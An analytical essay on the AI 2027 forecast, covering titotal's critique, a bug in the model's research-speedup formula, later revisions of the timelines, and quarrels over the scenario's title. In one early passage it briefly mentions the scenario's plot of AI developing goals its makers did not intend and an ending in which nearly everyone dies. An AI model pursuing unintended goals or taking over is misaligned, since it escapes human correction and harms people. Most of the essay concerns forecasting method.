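Steven Novella, a neurologist and science blogger, judged AI 2027 less harshly than Marcus did. In *The AI 2027 Scenario* (22 January 2026), he called it a "sci-fi worst-case scenario" and thought it unlikely, but he found its basic elements "all individually plausible". He thought it highly plausible that companies would rush ahead to beat their rivals, that governments would let them, and that people would be unable to predict what advanced AI would do. He did not discuss the revision.

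Novella's two judgements are compatible. A story with eight elements, each 70% likely given the ones before it, has about a 6% chance of happening in full. Novella and Marcus both think the full scenario is unlikely, but Marcus also thinks most of the individual steps are improbable.

Marcus and Novella both call AI 2027 a worst case, which is misleading. The description fits the ending in which nearly everyone dies, which Lifland thought less likely than not even if AI were misaligned. But the authors thought the main plot, in which AI automates its own research and develops goals its makers did not intend, was the most likely course of events.

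## Which criticisms of the forecasting model did the revision accept?

The AI Futures Project accepted that its April 2025 model had overstated how much AI would speed up AI research before it could take over all coding. It rejected the main technical objection, which came from titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who published a long critique in June 2025. titotal objected to the upward bend in the model's central curve, but the project now thinks it should have given that bend more weight. titotal also exposed a bug that had made the forecast about nine months too early. But most of the five-year shift in the model's date for a superhuman coder (SC) came from changes that the project has not credited to any critic.

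### How the April model worked

The group published two versions of the model, and titotal focused on the simpler one, which extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI can do the work of a superhuman coder.

It started from the 15-minute horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an 80% success rate, and assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought an SC would need a horizon of about ten years of human work. If a working month has 167 hours, as METR assumes, the horizon has to double a little over 16 times, which takes 73 months at a steady pace.

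The model then let the curve bend upwards. In 45% of its simulated futures, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the first took 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

The same 16 or so doublings would then take 37 months, about half as long. In another 45% of the simulations the pace stayed steady, and in the remaining 10% it slowed.

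Finally, the model accounted for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland assumed that AI was already making software research 1.1 times as fast, and that an SC would make it 8.5 times as fast. The multiplier rose between those two points, so the later doublings took much less calendar time. The model also added some time for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as an SC.

Counted from April 2025 without any speed-up, the two sums above give May 2028 with the bend and May 2031 without it. With every input at its middle value, the full model gave January 2027 and September 2028, so the assumed speed-ups brought the date forward by about 16 months with the bend and 32 months without it. The median of many random runs was August 2027.

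The second version, called "benchmarks and gaps", first estimated when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering. It then added guesses for how long AI would need to get from those scores to doing real work at an AI company. Its median forecast was December 2028.

### Should the curve bend?

titotal's main objection was to the bend. A curve whose doublings keep getting 10% shorter reaches infinity after 45 months, because the formula above can never exceed 4.5 / 0.1. The starting horizon plays no part in that limit. titotal cited a Reddit user who had cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median SC date of 2035.

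The authors replied briefly in June and at length in December 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of each doubling depends on how capable AI already is. By this reasoning, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last.

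titotal doubted that the data could settle this. To show why, titotal fitted two different curves to METR's results, and both matched them closely. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other was at a few months. The authors agreed with this part of the critique, and wrote that it would have been "very at home on our own blog". They also dropped one of their arguments for the bend, that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal had pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it really was.

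Their case now rests on two conceptual arguments. The first is that METR measures a task by how long it takes a human, so an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The second is that long tasks all draw on the same few skills, such as planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned to manage a one-year project should need to learn relatively little more to manage a two-year one.

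Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is enough to determine when the curve begins to bend or how sharply. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard various doublings would be before checking what his answers implied for the model. His estimates implied that each doubling needs about 7% less progress than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% less between weeks and years. The model uses a single rate throughout, so by his estimates its curve bends too early and then not sharply enough. He found no equally simple formula that fitted better, and settled on 8% for the new model. titotal was right that this part of the forecast is mostly judgement, and the authors say much the same.

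### The bug in the speed-ups

titotal had more success with the multiplier for AI's help with research. The formula could be run backwards as well as forwards, and for 2022 it gave a multiplier of about 0.6. Taken literally, AI tools had been slowing research down by 40%. Yet Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the model with Lifland, had estimated that they sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024.

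The authors first replied in June, saying that they had not had time to study this part of the critique and that the speed-ups seemed intuitively reasonable. They also doubted that titotal's points would move their overall median much, though Lifland later edited the comment to say that they might. By December they had found a bug. Lifland had meant the speed-up, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow by a constant factor, but the code applied that factor to the whole multiplier.

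At the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. The intended figure was 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The same two formulas give the other rows of this table.

| Point on the path to SC | Multiplier in the published code | Intended multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| As far back as the halfway point is ahead | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Start of the forecast | 1.10 | 1.10 |
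| A quarter of the way | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| Halfway | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Three quarters of the way | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| SC | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The endpoints are the same, which may be why nobody on the team noticed the bug. Fixing it alone made the median SC date nine months later. The fix also weakened another of titotal's arguments, that the bending curve fits past time horizons badly. That curve now fits them much better, and the steady one fits worse. The authors call the good fit largely luck, since they hadn't checked it before publishing.

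The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each under a bounty scheme for finding errors. Together, the corrections, including a few of the authors' own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder (SC) by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The bug accounts for nine of those 27 months. The authors did not itemise Johnson's corrections, but they describe the effect of their own as relatively small, so his may have moved the date further than titotal's.

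### A graph that did not come from the model

AI 2027's website showed a curve of rising time horizons beside METR's measurements. titotal established that the model had not produced the curve. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%, and the graph placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Alexander had nevertheless told readers that new OpenAI models "land on the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo also posted the comparison, but warned that it was far too early to call.

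The authors conceded in June that the graph did not closely represent the model, and apologised. Lifland had planned to replace the curve with an actual model run but ran out of time. They later found a separate bug in the graph that made the curve too high in 2025. In their defence, they pointed out that a typical model run that reached SC in March 2027 was lower in 2025 than the published curve, so the new results would have looked even better against the real forecast. That is true, but readers who took the comparison with the published curve as a test of the model were mistaken.

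Early results could do little to settle whether time horizons were following the long-run trend or the faster recent one, because the answer depended on the starting date. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. That implies a doubling time of about seven months (the long-run rate) if counted from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but about four months (the recent rate) if counted from the forecasting model's publication, where the simulations start.

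The authors also accepted criticism of how they used RE-Bench. They had fitted a curve to its scores, but the simulation used each forecaster's own estimate instead. titotal wrongly accused them of leaving that estimate out of the write-up and later withdrew the accusation. The authors admitted that their explanation had been unclear and basically agreed that the RE-Bench step was pointless. The December model doesn't include that step.

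Lifland and his co-authors did not accept titotal's broader conclusion that a model with so little empirical support should not guide anyone's decisions. Lifland answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on the next few decades, and ignoring AI amounts to assuming that it will arrive late. titotal declined to offer an alternative model and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland and his co-authors agreed with that advice, but added that such plans have to cover an early arrival as well. The two sides are closer here than the tone of the critique suggests, and disagree mainly over whether precise-looking dates help people prepare or make them overconfident. Lifland and his co-authors did add a disclaimer to the old forecast saying that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

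### How the December model works

The December model treats research as a production process. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power a company would need to train an equally capable AI with today's methods. A reader who had discussed the model with its authors set out its equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. In simplified form, the main ones are:

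- effective compute = computing power used for training × software efficiency
- research effort = research taste × experiment throughput
- growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

Experiment throughput depends on both coding labour and computing power for experiments, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Each extra coder working in parallel adds less than the last. By default, having a hundred times as many coders has the same effect as making the original team ten times as fast. In the model, one researcher in a thousand has at least 3.7 times the research taste of the median researcher.

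The model uses METR's trend only once, extending it to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) will need. As effective compute rises towards that level, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, which speeds up research and raises effective compute further. After AC, the date of full research automation depends mainly on how fast AI's research taste improves.

The exponent β in the last equation corrects a fault in the old model. When β is above zero, each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find. The old model's authors had left this effect out without realising it, so if AI doubled the pace of research, the model doubled the rate of software progress permanently.

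An example shows the difference. A company doubles its research effort every year, which is just enough to double its software efficiency each year because ideas keep getting harder to find (β is 1). AI then doubles the company's research effort all at once, on top of the usual growth. The table gives software efficiency as a multiple of its starting value.

| Years later | Without AI's help | With AI's help, ideas getting harder | With AI's help, old assumption |
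|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 1,024 |

With diminishing returns, AI's help puts the company about one year ahead of where it would have been. Under the old assumption, the company is five years ahead after five years, and its lead keeps growing.

The new model also makes a runaway takeoff less likely. In the old model, once AI had fully automated research, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before, so ten doublings took little more than three times as long as the first. In the new model, with Lifland's middle inputs, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, so ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first. The full forecast is faster because it also includes growth in computing power. In 38% of the new model's simulations, better taste alone still makes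 each doubling faster than the last.

### Where the five years came from

The AI Futures Project divided the shift into four parts. It compared one run of the old model with one run of the new model, using Lifland's middle inputs and a bending curve in both. The old model reached superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027, and the new one in December 2031.

| Change | Effect on the SC date | Critic credited |
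|---|---|---|
| New estimates for the inputs, mostly about the time-horizon trend | About 1 year later | None |
| Less help from AI before SC | About 2 years later | titotal, for the interpolation bug |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | About 1 year later | None |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year later | None |

The authors mention new results only in the first row. Lifland raised his doubling time from 4.5 to 5.5 months, and he now expected each doubling to be 8% easier than the last instead of 10%. In the ten-year example above, these two changes add 14 months before counting any help from AI. The authors attribute 0.6 years of the shift to the 80% time horizon, which had grown more slowly than they expected. They did not count Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at a 50% success rate.

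Two faults contributed to the second row. First, the old model neglected diminishing returns. The authors do not say that anyone outside had pointed this out, and titotal's criticism of the formula for the speed-ups was a different complaint. Second, the old model overestimated how much the AI systems that come before SC would help. The interpolation bug accounts for half of this overestimate, and the rest came from a deliberate choice that the authors now consider too optimistic. So titotal deserves credit for only part of the two-year correction.

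The changes in the last two rows are closer to new methods than to repairs. The old model counted only researchers' labour as an input to software progress, which left out the limit on how many ideas a company can test at once, however many coders it has. Adding experiments as an input was an obvious improvement, but the size of its effect depends on another set of estimates.

### Objections to the new model

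titotal had complained that the old model had far too many parameters for METR's eleven data points. The authors replied that a factor left out of the model still has to be guessed, only less openly. They then built a model with 33 inputs. METR's simpler timelines model is a cut-down version of it, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). titotal, when another forum user suggested reviewing the new model, showed little enthusiasm and wanted to see it tested against real data first. The group had gone some way towards this by starting its simulations in 2012, so that each run also had to reproduce the past.

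Most of the technical comments on the forum LessWrong were about the time horizon. The reader who summarised the equations found its role confusing, because nobody has defined what a horizon of several years means. Such an AI might replace an employee who still reports to a manager, or one who needs no supervision. The same reader thought that a requirement of 3 years, let alone 125, was "complete overkill" for automating enough coding to make experiments the bottleneck. One author, presumably Kokotajlo since the 125-year figure was Lifland's, agreed about the 125 years and said his own setting was lower for that reason. Another author said the team would have liked to estimate the requirement in other ways too, but had run out of time.

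Another commenter objected to the bend on the grounds that whether AI can replace a company's coders depends on its capability, which the time horizon only measures. Suppose we expect AC at capability level 4, where a steady curve would reach the required horizon, but then learn that the curve bends and will reach that horizon at level 2. AI at level 2 is no more capable than we thought it would be, so it is not obvious that AC should arrive earlier. The model still predicts an earlier date because it holds the required horizon fixed.

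One of the authors answered that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace coders. This is fair if the required horizon was chosen with a bending curve in mind, but otherwise the objection is still valid. Kokotajlo nearly conceded the objection in the announcement, where he wrote that if he switched to a steady curve, he might also have to change the required horizon because he would be interpreting horizons differently.

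Choosing a steady curve delays AC by five years, to 2034, if Kokotajlo's other inputs stay the same. If the horizon also doubles every four months, as it had recently, AC arrives in 2030. In a note published on 22 January 2026, one of the main researchers behind the time-horizon measure reported that changing only the setting for the bend can move AC anywhere between 2028 and 2050, a range more than four times as wide as the five-year revision (METR, 2026).

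The same note gives good reasons to be careful with the measurements. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR also warned that the 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so an AI that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The 0.6 years that the AI Futures Project attributed to slow growth in the 80% horizon may therefore partly reflect the fitting method. METR's researcher still stood by the long-run trend of horizons doubling every six to seven months.

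Some commenters thought the recent acceleration was temporary. One argued that companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, from a very low base. The commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a millionfold increase had at most doubled the total cost of training, but another would multiply it by a million. An author replied that his doubling time of 5.5 months was already slower than the recent trend. Kokotajlo had used the commenter's argument in the announcement to explain why he expected growth to slow again.

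Another commenter wanted a simpler model, arguing that a forecaster in 1990 would have predicted progress in computer chips better with a straight-line trend over time than with a model of investment. In reply, someone cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. An author also asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't alter the trend somewhat if a massive change would break it. That argument seems right, and it supports the decision to model computing power explicitly. It doesn't establish how large the effect should be, and another commenter asked what data the new model's estimate of diminishing returns was based on.

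Kokotajlo shared many of the doubts about time horizons. He wrote in the announcement that he was "quite nervous about relying so much on the METR horizon trend", though he considered it the best single source of evidence. He did not know whether AC required a horizon of one month or a hundred years. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and test on people. Forecasters might then be unable to tell a steady trend from one about to rise sharply.

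Lifland would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers work with AI's help, but there was no reliable series of measurements. He also gave some weight to revenue. The leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and was multiplying by about 4.1 each year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. He trusted this method less because fast-growing companies nearly always slow down.

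The AI Futures Project eventually acted on this criticism. Its 16 August 2026 update, subtitled "More methods for forecasting coding automation", added uplift and revenue to the time-horizon method. The group reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

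## Did the authors deserve credit for revising openly, or blame for the title?

The authors deserve both credit for revising openly and blame for the title. Kokotajlo and Lifland published their new forecasts alongside their old ones and admitted many of their mistakes. Three months later they used the same model to move their dates earlier. But they had titled the scenario with a year earlier than either man's median, and Kokotajlo has since said another title would have been better.

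### "Longer than 2027 when we published"

The quarrel over the title began in November 2025, before the AI Futures Model came out. Kokotajlo wrote on X that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and were now a bit longer still. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon answered, "bro what." Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) listed the exchange first and took the title "AI 2027" to mean that AGI would exist by 2027 if trends continued.

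Marcus thought a new date called for more than a footnote. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, argued that the title and the vivid story had overshadowed the uncertainty in the appendix. In December he added that "timelines keep expanding", which was true of these authors' forecasts then but not after April 2026.

Kokotajlo replied that the authors had considered 2027 the most likely year, that each had given it at least a 10% chance, and that his own median had moved to 2028 as they were finishing. His dates match the record, and roon's joke works only if the title was the forecast. But Krishnan was complaining about what readers noticed, and the authors can't answer that by pointing to what they had written.

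Lifland's experience supports Krishnan. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said the name was one reason so many people focused on the date of AGI, which they did more than the team had expected. Some readers were annoyed to find that 2027 wasn't the median forecast. He still thought the overall effect was good, because many people came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, which was roughly the authors' message.

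Within two weeks of AI 2027's launch, a reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, predicted a backlash from people who don't know how to read forecasts. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the reviewer wished that the authors had warned of it somewhere more visible than their first footnote. The reviewer also guessed that most of them gave superintelligence well under a 90% chance of arriving before 2045, which few people who knew only the title would have expected. The front-page note of 22 November was the right remedy, but it came more than seven months late.

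### A cost to other people's credibility

The harshest criticism from inside AI safety came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. On 20 December 2025, in a post titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he asked forum users to check his account of how Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had judged AI timelines (Yudkowsky, 2025). In the comments, he wrote that he had shaken his head at the title AI 2027. He thought it was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains "at the expense of more cooperative actors". He did not mention the revision.

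He argues that the AI Futures Project got the attention in 2025, but that if 2027 ends without anything like superintelligence, the public may also stop listening to other people who warn about AI, including those who never named a year.

A commenter thought Yudkowsky had implied some early dates himself. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. He replied to the commenter that saying "I don't know" is better than saying "a bunch of wrong stuff". That is reasonable advice for someone who has no view, but it's much harder to hold someone to a bet and a grim joke than to a published forecast.

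Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Yudkowsky. He argued that people who believe AGI is close should say so loudly, to give the problem the urgency it deserves and to allow themselves to be corrected if AGI doesn't arrive soon. Habryka also said he'd had some influence on how the group made AI 2027, so he was partly defending his own work.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thought the timelines were too aggressive but told Kokotajlo not to worry much about the title. He argued that if AI no longer looks like a normal technology by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the authors, and if it still does, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. This seems right about the choice between two nearby years, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint, which was about naming a year at all. His warning also can't be tested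 until the end of 2027.

### How the year got into the title

Kokotajlo told Yudkowsky that the group would probably have picked a different title if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch. They had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early on, before the project had a name. Kokotajlo first remembered arguing for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but then checked the survey the team had used to choose the name and found it was only his third choice, after "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". He had liked "What 2027 Looks Like" because it echoed his successful 2021 essay, and discussions had convinced him that the title should be short and include "27". Looking back, he thought that of the three, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been an improvement.

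So the authors chose the year on purpose. Even the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like" came with the web address superintelligence2027.com. One commenter also doubted that this title fit the scenario, which spends about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like and most of the rest on when powerful AI will arrive. A title without a year would have been safer but less informative. The best option may have been to give the scenario itself the subtitle that Astral Codex Ten used on launch day, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

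The group's next scenario, AI 2040, which Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, also has a year in its title. Readers are less likely to mistake it for a prediction, because much of it describes what the authors hope the American and Chinese governments will do.

### How much would a miss in 2027 count?

Habryka's defence is hard to combine with Kokotajlo's. If the title was a prediction, the authors can admit they were wrong when the year passes, but if 2027 was only the most likely of many years, they always thought they would probably miss it, so missing it gives them little to correct.

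Lifland told AXRP that he thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Suppose a sceptic gives it 2%, and a reader trusts the two forecasters equally. If 2027 ends without AGI, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome an 80% chance and the sceptic 98%, so the reader's trust in them should shift only slightly, from equal to a ratio of 80 to 98. The table compares this with a forecaster who means the title literally and gives AGI a 90% chance.

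| Chance given to AGI by the end of 2027 | Trust in this forecaster over the sceptic if AGI doesn't arrive | The same if AGI does arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 98% |

If the 2027 date proves wrong, Kokotajlo would lose almost nothing, while someone who had literally forecast that year would lose nearly everything. Most of the damage Yudkowsky feared would therefore come from people who judge the title and ignore the forecast. The authors can fairly call that a misreading, but they chose a title that encouraged it.

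The 10% probability in Kokotajlo's defence is also a low threshold, since someone whose median is 2028 probably gives 2028 and 2029 at least 10% each as well. The figure supports 2027 as a reasonable year for the story, which had to be set at some time, but it doesn't justify putting the year in the title.

### Who praised the revision?

Few well-known people explicitly praised the group for revising openly. Most of the praise came from readers who commented under the group's own posts, and few of them gave a full name.

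A physician commenting on the AI Futures Project's December announcement wrote that "the transparency is the feature". The physician compared the model to the ones doctors use for prognosis, which can improve through a better structure even without new patient data. This is a good defence of a revision that came mostly from better modelling. Another reader called the group's recent transparency "much improved since AI 2027", which is also a criticism of the April forecast. titotal was more generous about that period, and credited the authors with being open to criticism in the June 2025 critique, before most of the later revisions.

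On the forum copy of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a reader offered "kudos" for the thought that had gone into the model but found the number of parameters overwhelming. Using the model meant trusting whoever had estimated them. The reader also couldn't find the equations in one place and had asked an AI model to collect them. Kokotajlo invited the reader to the group's office, and after about an hour with Lifland and a colleague, the reader felt able to post a summary for others. The group was generous to give a critic that much help. But the model isn't yet easy to check if an expert reader needs an hour with its authors to follow it.

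The group also lost some trust by being candid. Kokotajlo had admitted that the model conflicted with his intuitions and that he was mostly going with the model. The reader whose trust had fallen because of the "4 year delay" quoted this back and asked, "if you don't have confidence in your thoughts, why should I?" The reader was wrong to hold the admission against Kokotajlo, who would have sounded surer if he had hidden the conflict but wouldn't have known any more. But the same reader also sensibly asked for small predictions, each under one forecaster's name, that people could check within months.

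### Were they following the mood?

Forecasters who revise openly can still be following fashion. In an episode recorded on 29 January, Rob Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, discussed how opinion swung during 2025. By his account, short timelines became popular across the AI world early in the year, after OpenAI released o1 and o3, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. In the second half of the year, he said, people's forecasts became longer than they had been before those models. Wiblin asked whether this was just a change of mood, confusion, or a run of research results that nobody could have predicted.

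Kokotajlo's record only partly fits the pattern. In February 2025, when by Wiblin's account short timelines were sweeping the field, Kokotajlo moved his median later, from 2027 to 2028. He later lengthened it further, along with everyone else.

Lifland's record fits better. His AGI median was 2035 in mid-2024, before the reasoning models, then 2032 that December and 2031 when AI 2027 came out. By November 2025 it was back at 2035. He gave reasons for most of these moves. He had brought his date forward because of early versions of the first model and surprisingly high scores on RE-Bench, and he pushed it back partly because of evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down.

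Lifland was less sure about the earlier changes to his forecast. In the group's January list of past forecasts, he wrote that he had forgotten why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but thought it was partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. Few forecasters would put that in writing. It's also direct evidence that the people around him affected his dates, and a model whose inputs depend so heavily on judgement can't remove that influence.

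### What should a forecaster publish?

One commenter under the group's January clarification wrote that it would be more interesting to know which facts or ways of thinking the authors had changed their minds about than to see new dates. Lifland pointed to the explanations at the end of the post and in the December announcement.

The commenter's own forecast shows why this matters. Its median moved by perhaps one year during 2025, to 2032 or 2033, but several beliefs behind it changed. AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad made some kinds of AGI in 2026 or 2027 more likely, while AI's uneven skills from training on checkable problems made other kinds less likely before 2030. Someone who saw only the medians would have missed these changes.

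The group's April 2026 update was good by this standard. Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled it "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and listed what had changed.

| What changed | January 2026 | April 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the time horizon to double, Kokotajlo | 5.5 months | 4 months | METR's new measurements |
| Time for the time horizon to double, Lifland | 5.5 months | 4.5 months | METR's new measurements |
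| Time horizon needed for an Automated Coder (AC), Kokotajlo | 3 years | 1 year | The "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AC median, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | The changes above, among others |
| AC median, Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | The changes above, among others |

Readers can check METR's measurements but not how impressed Kokotajlo was. They can still estimate how much his impression mattered, because he published both the old requirement and the new one. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take a little over six months at four months each, or less if the doublings speed up. His impression of one AI model therefore accounts for up to about a third of an 18-month shift, and readers who don't share it can set the requirement back to three years on the group's website.

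Forecast dates can also move when nobody has changed their mind. If someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening each year, their median is between six and seven years away. If a year passes without the event, the median is still that far away, so the forecast date has moved a year later. This explains little of the change in 2025, because the authors didn't expect AGI that year, but it will matter more if 2027 and 2028 pass without AGI. Readers can work out how much of a delay comes from the passing of time if they have the full range of probabilities, but not if they have only a median or a title.

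The reader who requested small predictions asked whether anyone could test the new model before an automated coder arrived or 2031 ended. Kokotajlo had told another commenter that he was eager for real measurements of how much AI speeds up research before it takes over all coding. The model also predicts that speed-up, and he said the group could adjust the model's settings if its prediction and the measurements diverged too much. He also gave a rough date for continual learning, meaning AI that keeps learning while people use it. AI 2027 places this in January 2027. Kokotajlo now expected researchers to have mostly solved it by January 2029 or 2030, though he noted that some Anthropic employees expected it in 2026.

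The scenario contained many more tests of this kind. Critics said its detailed dates made the story too convincing, but those dates also let the group calculate that the world was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

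## Did the delay prove the sceptics right?

The delay supported the sceptics' claim that 2027 was too early for AGI, though nobody can be sure until 2027 is over. It gave little support to the larger claim that AGI is decades away. In April, August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, and by November everyone who signed its update expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. The November change rests mostly on one study of one company, and there are good objections to it.

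### Who claimed to be right?

Marcus claimed outright vindication in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, his reply to Kokotajlo's November 2025 post. He quoted his own essay from that spring to show that the scenario's faults had been clear all along. He also predicted that AGI would not come in 2027 or in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and probably would not come this decade. On the last point, he wrote, Kokotajlo was "now with me".

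Kokotajlo's forecast doesn't support Marcus's conclusion that American policy and the American economy rested on a myth. Kokotajlo had written "around 2030", which means roughly even odds of AGI by then. If the decade ends with 2029, he did think AGI would probably arrive after it, but only by a small margin. Marcus's conclusion would follow only if AGI were very unlikely any time soon, and Kokotajlo gave it nearly even odds by 2030.

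Krishnan's December 2025 remark that "timelines keep expanding" was accurate at the time, but "keep" suggests that they will continue to expand, and a forecaster's past revisions don't show which way the next one will go. If Kokotajlo had expected to move his forecast to a later date again, he should have done so immediately.

eWeek's January article on the revision cited two people who work on AI risk, and neither claimed a victory. Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, said that AI was good at some things and poor at others, and that this was pushing many forecasts later. In eWeek's account, he thought a scenario like AI 2027 would require AI with far more practical skill, and that institutions, infrastructure and politics slow everything down. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, questioned whether "AGI" still had a clear meaning. The word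 made sense when AI could only play chess or Go, he said, but today's systems are already general in a messy, incomplete way.

### Too early, or decades too early?

None of the four said in these remarks that AGI was decades away, and Marcus had earlier declined to rule out AGI within ten years. The idea that it was decades away still affected the whole dispute, partly because the meaning of a "long" timeline had changed. Transformer cited AI policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that a short timeline used to mean decades, whereas in some circles a single decade now counts as long.

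In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go. People often accept or reject these views together, but someone can accept that AI will automate much of AI research and still doubt that it will happen by a given year. A later date is much stronger evidence against the predicted speed than against the predicted direction.

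The length of the delay also matters. AI 2027 has superintelligence arriving about 33 months after publication. If it arrived 20 years after publication, in 2045, events would be moving at about 14% (33/240) of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project's revision does not come close to that large a slowdown.

People who believe in long timelines can reasonably reply that progress need not slow down evenly. AI could keep up with the scenario on every test for two years and then stall on work that no test captures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. He and Lifland differ crucially on how well benchmark scores indicate that AGI is approaching. If Erdil is right, a good record on benchmarks is no evidence against him, but by the same argument a delay of a few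 years is hardly evidence for him.

### How far behind the scenario was the world?

On 12 February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It scored each measurable prediction by the pace of progress, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The combined score was about 65%, but individual scores varied widely.

| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
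| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading AI company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon, compared with a model run at the scenario's speed | 1 | 1.04 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon, compared with the curve the group had drawn wrongly | 1 | 0.66 |

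Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. They had expected AI assistants to be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable and little used, and this was roughly how 2025 went.

The scenario's worst result concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research, which is missing from the table because nobody can measure it directly. Everything in the story after early 2027 depends on this speedup. Lifland and Kokotajlo now thought that AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally assumed for April, which put the speedup some eight months behind after only nine months. They explained that they had mostly lowered their estimate of the starting level, and that the help had not grown unusually slowly since. That distinction is fair, but the sceptics could reasonably have made more of this result than of the 65%.

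In the scenario, the takeoff starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends in superintelligence 33 months after publication. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing by 0.65 lengthens those intervals to 32 and 51 months.

| Pace compared with AI 2027 | Takeoff starts | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
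| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This calculation assumes that the later stages of the scenario will be delayed by the same proportion as the early ones. The result could easily be too early or too late, because those later stages depend mostly on a feedback loop that had barely begun in 2025.

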